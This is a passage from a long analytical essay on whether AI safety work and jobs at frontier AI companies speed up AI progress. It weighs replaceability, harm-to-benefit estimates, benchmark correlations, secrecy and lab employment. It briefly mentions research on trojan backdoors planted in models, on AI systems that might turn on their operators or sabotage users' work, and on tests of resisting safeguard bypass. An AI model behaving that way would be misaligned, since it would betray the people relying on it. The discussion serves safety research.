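The evidence doesn't settle which row is closest. The preliminary AI Impacts data is evidence against the last row, since large advances had no visible effect on later growth rates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a 60% chance that, once AI has given AI research an initial boost, software progress will keep accelerating for some time. That gives the second row some support. But chips take time to make, so as long as researchers need more of them, AI progress will probably depend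 partly on chip production, an outside trend.

How much a discovery shortens timelines could depend heavily on when it is made. In most of the simulations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), research output rises to between 300 and 3,000 times its present level by 2035. At 1,000 times, the field would need less than a minute and a half to make the progress that now takes a day, so a discovery that saves a day in 2026 would save almost no time in 2035.

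Conjecture's writers also described progress as an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers run out of ideas in one direction and then levels off. This works against their argument, because the growth rate falls as the curve flattens. Halfway up the standard S-curve, the growth rate is half what it was at the start, so a 1% gain saves twice as much time.

Their better argument, made in the comments, was that chain-of-thought prompting had made models more impressive and so attracted more investment. A discovery like that may raise the growth rate itself. If growth is exponential and a discovery permanently raises its rate by 1%, AGI arrives about 1% sooner, which is 36 days if it was ten years away but less than four days if it was one year away. Anyone applying this argument to a particular paper has to show that the paper would attract investment or speed up other research for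 years, which a modest improvement to one model usually won't do.

The exponential formula also offers a check on the ChatGPT estimates. If AI investment doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2–5% puts it 10–26 days ahead of schedule. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is somewhat lower, as expected if AI progress depends on more than money. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is too long to explain without the extra race effects he described.

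### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Christiano thought that RLHF was inevitable, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. By the time of ChatGPT, the only other capabilities laboratory that had set up its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues more generally that few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and that they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so a useful idea could go unused for a long time even if it seemed obvious.

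Finding a method a year before others would have found it can bring AGI forward by much less than a year. On an exponential curve, a 1% gain saves five days. But if the method gives the same 1% gain whenever people adopt it, AI is at the same level a year later in either case, and AGI arrives on the same date. In the faster-than-exponential model, having the method early makes AI improve more quickly during that year, which brings AGI forward by about 1% of the year, or 3.6 days.

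An early discovery also saves other people from having to make it. If ten researchers would each have spent six months on it, they gain five person-years for other work. In a field of 6,000 people, this is worth about seven hours of progress. So a paper can shorten timelines slightly even if another team would soon have published the same result, and the size of this effect may depend little on how long that team would have taken.

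The corresponding argument about jobs is that an AI company can always hire someone else. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. Hiring is imperfect, but a person who gets an offer has some reason to believe that they would do the job better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the company is short of talented people, in which case one more employee lets it do more work. And if the person declines, the candidate hired instead would otherwise have done something else, which might have been a job at another AI company. If that company also hires a replacement, the chain of hiring ends only when someone enters from outside the field or a position stays empty. A worker who is easy for one company to replace can therefore still add to the industry's total labour.

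People can also easily apply replaceability to the harms of their work but not to its benefits. Habryka complained that people who worked on RLHF said it wouldn't have happened without them when describing its benefits for safety. If someone else would have produced the same method a month later, the direct safety benefit of their work was also only a month of earlier access. Christiano could answer that this month was still valuable because it let researchers start sooner on the problems RLHF doesn't solve. But AI companies also had that extra month to improve their products.

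The philosopher Derek Parfit used an imagined rescue in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to show why it matters what others would do. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises the lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Parfit thinks you should go. Someone who claimed credit for a quarter of the hundred lives would count 25 lives saved by staying and only ten by leaving, so they would stay, and the ten would die unnecessarily.

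But replaceability doesn't always excuse harm. Parfit also imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, but both act wrongly because together they kill someone. A commenter under Christiano's post similarly noted that if a company needs both of its founders, each can take credit for the whole company, so their separate contributions add up to twice the company. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

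### When is an effect too small to count?

Almost every estimate for an individual is a matter of days, hours or minutes. Parfit thinks effects this small can still matter. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony, and Parfit thinks each torturer acts wrongly.

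He makes the same point about benefits. In his example, many wounded people lie thirsty in the desert, and as many donors each have a pint of water. If a donor pours their pint into a shared water cart, each wounded person gets perhaps one extra drop. Nobody would notice the drop, but a donor who keeps the pint for that reason withholds a whole pint from people who need it.

Shortening timelines by a few days is usually different from both examples, because the harm is a small chance of a very large loss rather than a slight worsening for everyone. Safety research either finishes in time or doesn't, and a few days probably won't affect the outcome. Parfit discusses this kind of risk too, with the example of engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a part of a nuclear reactor will fail disastrously. With enough parts, reactors and days, they will soon have taken the risk a million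 times.

Christiano thought his work had shortened the timeline by about four days. If each year lost from the timeline adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, four days add about 0.05 points. With 8 billion people alive, that is more than four million expected deaths. Nobody could ever observe such a small change in risk, so the lack of a detectable effect is very little evidence about how much it matters.

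Any good the work did would be just as hard to observe. If RLHF lowered the risk by 0.05 points by letting researchers study real failures sooner, that would have made up for the four days, but nobody could have observed it. The anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours puts the harm at 1/6,000 but gives no number for the benefits of the experience gained, saying only that they are "likely to be much larger". A 1/6,000 share in something that might kill everyone isn't obviously small, and a future safety researcher may also be one of thousands, with a similarly small share of the benefits. The adviser may still be right, but the argument depends on the size of those benefits and on the adviser's belief that losing time now does little harm compared with being better prepared later.

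## When should safety researchers pursue or publish work that also makes AI more capable?

Safety researchers mostly shorten timelines by accident, while doing work that also lowers the risk. The harm from the speed-up should be weighed against that benefit. A commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* used three factors to estimate that, across the whole field, the harm offsets 1–10% of the benefit. But the commenter thought other people in the field would put one of those factors ten or a hundred times higher, which could make the harm larger than the benefit.

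### The three-factor estimate

The first factor, *A*, is the share of AI researchers who work on preventing an existential catastrophe. The commenter put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines such work.

*B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore their projects' side effects, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.

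*C* is the harm done by a month of capability progress divided by the good done by a month of safety progress. The commenter set it at 10, because bringing AI forward by a month takes a month away from everyone who is preparing for it. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, the loss is ten times what a month of safety research is worth. (These letters are the commenter's and have nothing to do with the *B* and *C* in earlier formulas.)

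Suppose safety researchers are 10% of the field, their work advances capabilities a tenth as much as working on capabilities directly would, and a month of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. In a month, they make one month of safety progress. Had they worked on capabilities, they would have supplied about 10% of a month's capability progress, so as a side effect they supply 1% of a month, or about seven hours. The harm is therefore 10% of the benefit. If safety researchers are only 1% of the field, the harm is 1% of the benefit. In general, the ratio of harm to benefit is *A* × *B* × *C*.

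The commenter thought even this was too high. Setting *C* at 10 means that safety research accounts for a tenth of everything that lowers the risk, but the calculation counts capabilities research as the only thing that brings AI closer. The commenter guessed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of that progress. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.3–3%, and the commenter's own estimate was about 1%.

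The commenter's impression was that the wider safety community puts *B* at about 1, or about 10 for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a percentage of the benefit when *C* is 10.

| *B* | *A* = 1% | *A* = 10% | Range after the 30% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 0.3–3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 3–30% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% | 30–300% |

The commenter would consider the side effects worth taking into account if *B* were 1, and a major factor in choosing a project if *B* were 10. In the bottom row, safety research could do up to three times as much harm as good even after the correction.

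However, that worst case is hard to believe. If a tenth of all researchers each advanced capabilities ten times as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher, they would produce more than half of all capability progress. A *B* of 10 is more plausible for a few exceptional people, but then *A* has to be smaller. If these people are 0.1% of the field and make nearly all the safety progress, the harm is 10% of the benefit, or 3% after the correction.

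### From the field to a single project

The ratio is the same for one average safety researcher as for all of them together, so it gives a rough test for a single project. With *C* at 10 and the 30% correction, an average safety project does net harm only if *B* is above 3.3 when *A* is 10%, or above 33 when *A* is 1%. It would have to speed up capabilities at least three times as much as the same effort spent directly on capabilities.

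The limits are lower for a project that does little for safety. If it achieves a tenth as much as the average safety project, they fall to 0.33 and 3.3. The commenter thought most people who call a project harmful really doubt that it helps with safety at all. A project that doesn't help would be bad even if it had no effect on timelines, so the argument should be about whether it helps.

Soares could object that most projects do parallel work, which doesn't make up for lost serial time. This would mean a much higher *C* for those projects. The commenter disputed Soares's claim that safety progress is serial and capability progress parallel, and said he had offered no real evidence for it.

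If two topics are equally good for safety, the commenter would choose the one that does less for capabilities. But the commenter guessed that avoiding 30% of safety topics entirely would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting back all of them evenly, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and duplicate each other's work. That is a lot of damage to accept for removing a harm worth a few percent of the benefit, unless the avoided topics account for a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

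The estimate covers only side effects. The commenter found it more plausible that safety-motivated people shouldn't work directly on capabilities, but thought Conjecture had overstated that case too. Conjecture's writers replied that their main concern was deliberate acceleration that people defend as useful for alignment.

### How 2026 changes the factors

The commenter expected *C* to rise as more of the world responded to AI. By late 2026, the people who would lose time include legislators, outside evaluators and many more safety researchers than in 2023. If there are 30 equally important kinds of preparation instead of ten, *C* is 30 and the ratio triples. Overhang lowers *C*, because some of the time lost now may be regained later. If half the value of that time is regained, *C* is half as large. But there is less reason to expect this as AI does more of the research.

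AI agents now write code and run experiments, so safety's share of all research effort, including agents' work and the computing power they use, is a better measure of *A* than a count of people. If companies give most of their agents capabilities work, *A* falls. Side effects then matter less relative to the benefit, because each hour of safety work is a larger share of the total safety work.

*B* probably varies more between projects now than it used to. Developers may learn little about making a model smarter from testing whether it will sabotage its users' work. But a tool that lets agents run safety experiments without supervision can often let them run capabilities experiments too, and every company could copy it.

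Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 3%, *C* is 30, and the 30% correction still applies. A sabotage test with a *B* of 0.05 then does harm worth about 1% of its benefit. An experiment tool with a *B* of 1 does harm worth 27% of its benefit, and one with a *B* of 5 does more harm than good. If automation has made research responsible for 60% of AI progress instead of 30%, each harm doubles relative to the benefit. The field's average is a poor guide to the effects of an experiment tool, so the tool's builders should make their own estimate.

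### Judging work by its balance of safety and capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a standard that doesn't require estimating timelines. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. The method would count as progress only if it improved the balance between the two. To be more cautious, researchers would avoid general capability gains altogether.

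They argue that a smarter model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if it has bad goals or someone misuses it. So a higher score on a safety test doesn't show that the world is safer if the model has also become more capable.

Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of accuracy comes with two extra points on a safety test. A new method that adds three points of accuracy and six of safety doesn't improve the balance, because ordinary progress would have brought the same six points. A method that adds three points of accuracy and ten of safety improves the balance by four points, but it fails the more cautious standard because it also makes the model more accurate.

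Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this reasoning to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Improving accuracy makes a model more capable, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They also warn that training models on people's preferences about ordinary tasks can make them more intelligent in general, since people prefer smarter models.

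Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that these researchers could work on many neglected problems without doing so, and that the rest of the field will supply stronger models anyway. They differ most here from the commenter, who expects researchers to lose a lot by avoiding topics. Researchers lose little by following the cautious standard if equally good topics are easy to find. Otherwise, the standard can rule out a project whose side effects would cancel only 3% of its benefit.

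Their tests of capability can also miss commercial effects. Making a model more honest might leave its accuracy unchanged but persuade businesses to use it where a false answer would be costly. The extra revenue could pay for a larger model.

### The checklist applied to one paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a checklist, the X-Risk Sheet, to help authors think about these effects. In one part, authors explain how their research could make advanced AI safer. In the part about capabilities, they explain why the work improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might speed up capabilities or the arrival of existential risks. They then tick a box if the work advances ordinary capabilities tasks, contributes to general goals such as planning or efficiency, measures something that general intelligence predicts, or improves safety only by improving capabilities.

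Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for *Neural Cleanse*, a paper about trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger. The paper's method searches for possible triggers and uses them to remove the behaviour. They explain that this could help developers find other hidden behaviour in future systems, including a system's plan to turn on its operators. They think the method is so specific to trojans that it is unlikely to improve general capabilities. They warn that armies might trust AI more, and so use it in more weapons, if trojans could be reliably removed. They judge that this matters less than the reduced risk of an attacker taking control of an AI system.

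Their sheet for a paper on anomaly detection, or recognising unusual inputs and behaviour, describes a more direct side effect. A model that can estimate its own uncertainty could select which examples to learn from next, which might make training more efficient. They consider this a small concern because this kind of training isn't very powerful yet, and researchers working on it and on anomaly detection have rarely borrowed from each other.

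The sheet gives authors a reason to look for side effects they might otherwise overlook. But it doesn't require an estimate of how many days the work would take off the timeline, and authors assess their own papers. Someone who believes that training efficiency is about to improve greatly could fill in the anomaly-detection sheet honestly and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Do safety tests just measure general ability?

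Hendrycks later worked on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of whether safety and capability are separate in practice. The team combined standard capability benchmarks into a single score for each of several dozen models, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means exactly the same order, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The results below are for models trained to chat.

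| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that graders prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three attacks) | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81% to −88% |

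Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They found it hard to predict from argument alone which benchmarks would correlate highly with capability, and they recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report that correlation.

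A high correlation is a good reason to doubt that a safety project is needed. If better models will avoid misconceptions anyway, safety researchers could work on flattery, which got worse in more capable models. But the study compared different models, so it can't show how a particular method changes a model's abilities. A method that makes a model better at avoiding misconceptions might teach it nothing else, even though the best models tend to avoid them. To find *B*, researchers would have to apply the method to one model and measure both effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

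How closely a safety benchmark tracks capability can also depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. One measure had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it also rewards correct answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the ability to recognise safe behaviour correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

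Small samples are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between recognising safe behaviour and MMLU scores with nine models, but only 0.16 with a larger sample. They also saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared with 18 models.

Newer behavioural tests mostly suggest that capability gains don't by themselves make models safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' overall quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that researchers can improve safety separately from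 capability. But safety tests with the same label often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that models' rankings correlated consistently across capability benchmarks for the same concept, but not across safety benchmarks for the same concept. Researchers should therefore use more than one safety test before claiming that a method improves the balance between safety and capability.

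### Keeping results private

Researchers who decide to do a piece of work must still decide whether to publish it. MIRI's 2018 policy was to keep most results internal, usually releasing one only if someone expected this to have a specific benefit for safety. According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, people at MIRI were also reluctant to share their thinking in conversations with other alignment researchers.

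An insider quoted in the post later said that MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). MIRI had believed that Soares and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities, and that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, it might spread to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's progress. The insider thought MIRI didn't have enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

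In terms of the three-factor estimate, MIRI was assuming a very high *B* for its own ideas. Outsiders can't check that assumption without seeing the ideas. Byrnes said this was why he couldn't tell who was right, and pointed out that some people at MIRI presumably disagreed with the insider, or the policy wouldn't have existed. He also doubted that everything MIRI withheld was alignment research. Another commenter thought the policy had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about its research, but wished MIRI had explained its views sooner. This commenter said MIRI was publishing a lot more by the time of the 2023 discussion.

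The post also quotes less drastic advice for interpretability researchers from Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. They say researchers can choose a safer topic, or a safer area within interpretability. Researchers who are confident they can do riskier work safely should keep up with the ways interpretability can improve capabilities and consider sharing results only with selected people.

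The factor *C* can also help with the decision to publish. If *C* is 10, publishing a result is worthwhile when it saves the safety field more than ten times as much time as it takes off the timeline, so a result that saves safety researchers a week can bring AI forward by up to about 17 hours before it does net harm. If *C* is 100, the limit is less than two hours. Sharing the result only with safety researchers may keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm, if it doesn't leak and AI developers don't need it to make their systems safe.

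### Ideas that others will find anyway

Byrnes withholds some ideas because other people will have to discover them. If an idea is true, important and necessary for building AGI, he sees no need to publish it early. He considers it a clear win to keep thinking about the idea in private, then talk freely about the safety work that depends on it once someone else has published it.

The answer depends on what is delaying AGI. Suppose others will find the idea in three years, and AGI will arrive two years after the idea becomes public. If Byrnes publishes now, AGI arrives in two years, and if he doesn't, it arrives in five. Other safety researchers have two years to study the idea in either case, but if he withholds it, they also have three more years for their other work.

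Now suppose a chip shortage means AGI will take five years whatever he does, and developers need the idea only near the end. If he publishes it, other safety researchers have five years to study it instead of two. When an idea is necessary for AGI but isn't what delays it, keeping it secret mainly slows safety research.

The time gained by withholding an idea may also be short-lived. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano said that a particularly bad reason for AI progress to be slow is that people have overlooked simple methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, because developers can adopt them quickly later. A researcher who withholds an idea like that may gain time at first but lose much of it when everyone catches up. It makes more sense to withhold an idea that would take years to turn into working systems, but it is also harder to know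 in advance that such an idea will work.

### What secrecy and withdrawal cost safety research

307th mainly objects that holding back research makes safety work worse, because researchers avoid promising topics and can't get help with ideas they aren't allowed to discuss. Byrnes agrees that sharing information freely produces better alignment research faster. He adds that publishing only some results may not be enough, because the withheld ones could turn out to be essential.

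Safety results also have to reach the people who build AI. One commenter under 307th's post divided the task into finding a solution, getting every leading company to use it, and making sure nobody later builds an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could find a solution, and was certain that it couldn't do the other two. Another commenter said that avoiding alignment research because it improves AI is like refusing to build steering wheels and airbags because they improve cars.

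Withdrawing from capabilities work can also harm safety research. 307th expects alignment research to get worse because researchers would have less access to computing power, practical knowledge and the most advanced models. 307th also expects developers to be less likely to read their work. How much this matters depends on the research. Byrnes doubts that cutting-edge models are as important for alignment as many people think, and a commenter who believes the best alignment work is theoretical sees little need for large models.

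The same commenter argued that unnecessary caution would do little harm, because it would slow capabilities research more than alignment research. This can't be true if only safety researchers hold back. If *A* and *B* are both 10% and all safety researchers stopped for a month, they would delay safety progress by a month and capability progress by about 1% of a month. The argument works only if AI companies stop their own capabilities work too, which the commenter also suggested.

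Junior researchers probably have more to lose from caution than senior ones. Another commenter suggested that people should worry less about side effects early in their careers and take more care as they advance, because they might otherwise become too afraid to do anything. A student's first interpretability paper is unlikely to change what the leading companies build, and writing it may teach the student how to do research.

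### Openness and redaction in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of safety tests have been fairly open. *PropensityBench* compares its safety scores with general capability, much as Ren and colleagues recommended. Wang and colleagues went further and released the logs and analysis code needed to check their results. Publishing this kind of work probably does little to shorten timelines, because it describes how existing models behave rather than how to train better ones. A developer could still use a test to find and fix a model's weaknesses, but that would usually be why the test was published.

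Companies have been more guarded about how they make progress. In 2026, Anthropic let METR's evaluators see internal evidence that it then kept out of the published report. This is close to what Shovelain and Mckernon advise, since outside experts could assess the evidence without every competitor reading it. But Cotra hadn't seen the redacted material, so she had to rely on assumptions to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. That estimate affects how much a lost month matters, so keeping the evidence private also makes it harder for other researchers to decide what to publish.

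## Should people worried about AI risk work at frontier AI companies?

A researcher can keep a risky result private, but almost everything an employee does at a frontier AI company helps that company succeed. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of these jobs speed up AI, including jobs in sales and human resources. But it also thinks a frontier company is the best place to work for some people who want to reduce the risk.

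80,000 Hours has grown more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies since it first published its guide to them in June 2023. The original version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages. By May 2024, events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such work. The August 2024 edition dropped this advantage and advised readers not to make influence a big part of their reason for joining. In September 2026, the recommendation was still "it's complicated". The guide also discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

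### Which jobs speed up AI most?

80,000 Hours expects jobs that scale up models (training bigger ones on more data with more computing power) to speed up AI the most. Better algorithms and data may also matter a lot. It thinks fine-tuning finished models and building applications speed up AI less directly, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model. The table compares five kinds of work, based mostly on the guide's judgements.

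| Work | Effect on speed | Effect on risk | Does its value depend on the company's conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up models | Largest | Raises it, unless the company uses its lead well | Almost entirely |
| Products, sales and fundraising | Indirect, through revenue and investment | Raises it, with the same exception | Almost entirely |
| Alignment research | Some, because controllable models are more useful | Probably lowers it, but projects vary | Partly |
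| Security | Little | Lowers it by making models harder to steal | Very little |
| Policy | Little, and it may slow AI | Lowers or raises it, depending on which laws the company supports | Heavily |

Security work is the easiest to justify. Even a reckless company does less harm if nobody can steal its models, and a thief who fails has to spend time building their own. Policy staff are in a more awkward position because they are writing rules for their own employer and its competitors, though 80,000 Hours credits them with helping to bring about the US executive order on safe AI.

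The guide's ranking of technical jobs dates from 2024 and may understate the effect of some products. AI agents now do part of the companies' research, so an engineer who improves a coding agent for customers may also be speeding up that research.

### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance AI capabilities, and published the 11 replies it received in *Anonymous advice*. It chose people it knew disagreed, so the number of replies on each side doesn't show which view is most common in the field.

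Three of the experts came close to ruling such jobs out. One said there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and advised readers to find an employer that neither advances the frontier nor publishes its methods. Another argued that the best researchers each account for a large share of progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up safety research and slows capabilities research.

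The third expert used an example to argue that waiting for better models before working on alignment is a mistake. In the example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one, and humanity survives only 5 years after AGI arrives. Those 5 years are enough for half the work. Researchers must spend 10 years on the other half beforehand, so they will fail if AGI arrives sooner than that. This expert would accept capabilities research only if it were done in strict privacy, by a team able to recognise that its own system is unsafe.

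A fourth expert was sceptical by default but thought the benefits of some capabilities work outweighed its harms. Two others said it depends on the type of work. One defended methods that use AI to help people supervise AI, arguing that a complete solution to alignment will need them. The other advised against work on the main bottlenecks to AGI, such as training large models more efficiently, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. This expert would turn down such work even if it offered career benefits, but told students not to worry about their projects.

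The remaining five were more open to these jobs. One wrote that people in the effective altruism community "overfocus on the badness of speeding capabilities", given that a single engineer usually has little effect. Another thought most people early in their careers should accept a technical job at an AI company if it suits them, since they would gain more in skill than they would add to capabilities. A third agreed that people could join to learn skills, provided they keep friends who worry about AI risk, but would advise only very senior people to join in order to lobby for safety.

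The most unusual reply came from an expert who thought the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with each other in good faith. In this expert's view, an employee could justify capabilities work by lowering, without deception, one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. Lowering it by 1% would be enough, but 0.1% might be too little. The expert still thought that an employee with an idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably keep it from their employer. No employee could measure a 1% change in trust, and the expert advised anyone who can't judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

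### Access, influence and credibility

The strongest reason for a safety researcher to join is access. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. People who design safety procedures can also work with the staff who will have to follow them. A researcher who studies deception in the newest models gains a lot from this access, but a theorist may gain very little.

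Influence over the company is a weaker reason to work there. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. Staff were able to overrule the board, but they used that power to bring Altman back. Despite having employees who worried about AI risk, OpenAI also reportedly didn't keep a public promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Several senior members of the team left in spring 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved it.

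The third reason is that people listen to warnings from leading AI researchers. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, 307th argued that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments that no pause was necessary. As evidence, 307th pointed to the researchers listed first among the signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on AI risk, who were prominent because they had advanced AI.

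A commenter replied that the public has less reason to believe warnings about AI if most of the people giving them depend for their pay on a company that is building AGI. The commenter said that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal, for example, gain credibility from not working at the top companies.

307th answered that Russell and Bengio had earned their reputations by publishing research that made AI more capable. People in the alignment community now discourage such research, so 307th expected fewer of the next generation of professors to worry about the risk. The commenter thought this would take decades to matter, and said nobody objected to the kind of writing that had persuaded the two men. 307th thought it could happen faster, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and had made AI risk prominent by 2022, but conceded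 that the biggest names had been in the field for decades.

Both sides can be right about Russell and Bengio. They became authorities through AI research, and they are more believable because they don't work for the companies. But their example is a weak reason to take a job at a frontier company. Someone who wants to become a respected critic can do academic research instead, and anyone who expects dangerous AI within five years has too little time to build a reputation like theirs.

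Insiders can describe what is happening now, which is one advantage they have over professors. Companies have sometimes made this difficult. Until May 2024, OpenAI financially pressured departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind but has since dropped them.

### Why safety staff may achieve less than they hope

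People who advise against joining object that companies choose which safety work to support. Research that makes the next model easier to sell gets resources, and an employee who meant to work on long-term dangers may end up improving a product. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles instead.

Opponents also doubt that a new employee could raise the alarm at the right time. Companies will probably show their most sensitive results only to senior staff. Someone who speaks out will lose access, so they can do it only once. AI is unlikely to become dangerous at one obvious moment, so they may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late. Changing the company's direction is even harder, because the employee has to gain influence without adopting the views of the people who promote them.

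Several of the experts who favoured joining shared this last concern. One had noticed that people at companies working on capabilities tend to come to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that wishful thinking and social pressure were the cause. This expert recommended that alignment researchers spend part of their careers inside these companies and part outside.

Critics also dispute the value of the training, arguing that frontier companies are so selective that anyone they hire as a researcher can probably already do good work elsewhere. This objection is reasonable for experienced researchers, but a recent graduate hired for their promise may still have a lot to learn at such a company.

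These objections apply much less to security work, where the company's commercial interests mostly match the public's. They are most serious for people who take a capabilities job in the hope of influencing the company later, because such people speed up AI from the start and may never gain that influence.

### Should the most careful company stay ahead?

Some people would accept faster progress if it kept the most careful company in the lead. That company could study dangerous systems before anyone else had them, and set standards for others to copy. 80,000 Hours cites the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within a year, apparently influenced by Anthropic's.

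The trade depends on how much safer the careful company is. Let *q* be the increase in its chance of building the decisive system first, and *D* the difference between the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it and the risk if the careful company does. Speeding up is worthwhile when

*qD* > *h*Δ*t*.

Suppose *D* is 10 percentage points and each lost year adds 5 points of risk. Raising the careful company's chance by one percentage point then makes up for about a week of lost time. If *D* is only 2 points, the same increase makes up for a day and a half. If rivals speed up to match the careful company, *q* returns to zero and the lost time brings no benefit.

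In 2023, a commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* wrote that OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival. The commenter thought Anthropic's expected impact seemed good, because it sped up AI much less and had a more credible claim to be safer than its rivals. But the commenter felt "significant unease" about Anthropic's plan and said "it's not something I would do personally". Conjecture's writers asked why someone would refuse to carry out a plan they believed was good. They argued that a plan should be presumed bad if it speeds up AI and makes even its defenders uneasy.

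The two statements are compatible if the commenter weighs moral rules as well as expected results, and the comment mentions "a broader set of moral intuitions". The calculation could also be right for Anthropic as a whole but wrong for someone with better work to do elsewhere.

Others distrusted the plan because it depends on the character of a few people. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak (2023) quotes Habryka summarizing the plan as "we are the good guys". Habryka said he could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he could judge that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He thought that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, the company was just one more in an arms race.

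In 2025, a critic went further and argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since before they founded the company. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and several colleagues had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and the computing power used to train it. They gave safety reasons for moving fast, including that others would soon do the same and that OpenAI could make the models safe before releasing them. The critic replied that Google had invented the underlying technology but didn't invest heavily in scaling it until after ChatGPT. OpenAI also opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020, the year it announced the model.

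The critic, who was deliberately arguing one side, guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that this group had removed most of the obstacles. No one can check that guess, and it doesn't settle whether someone should join Anthropic now, since turning down a job can't undo GPT-3. But the episode is a warning about the reasoning behind the plan, because the researchers expected to control what happened after they had sped up AI, and then found that OpenAI's management made the decisions.

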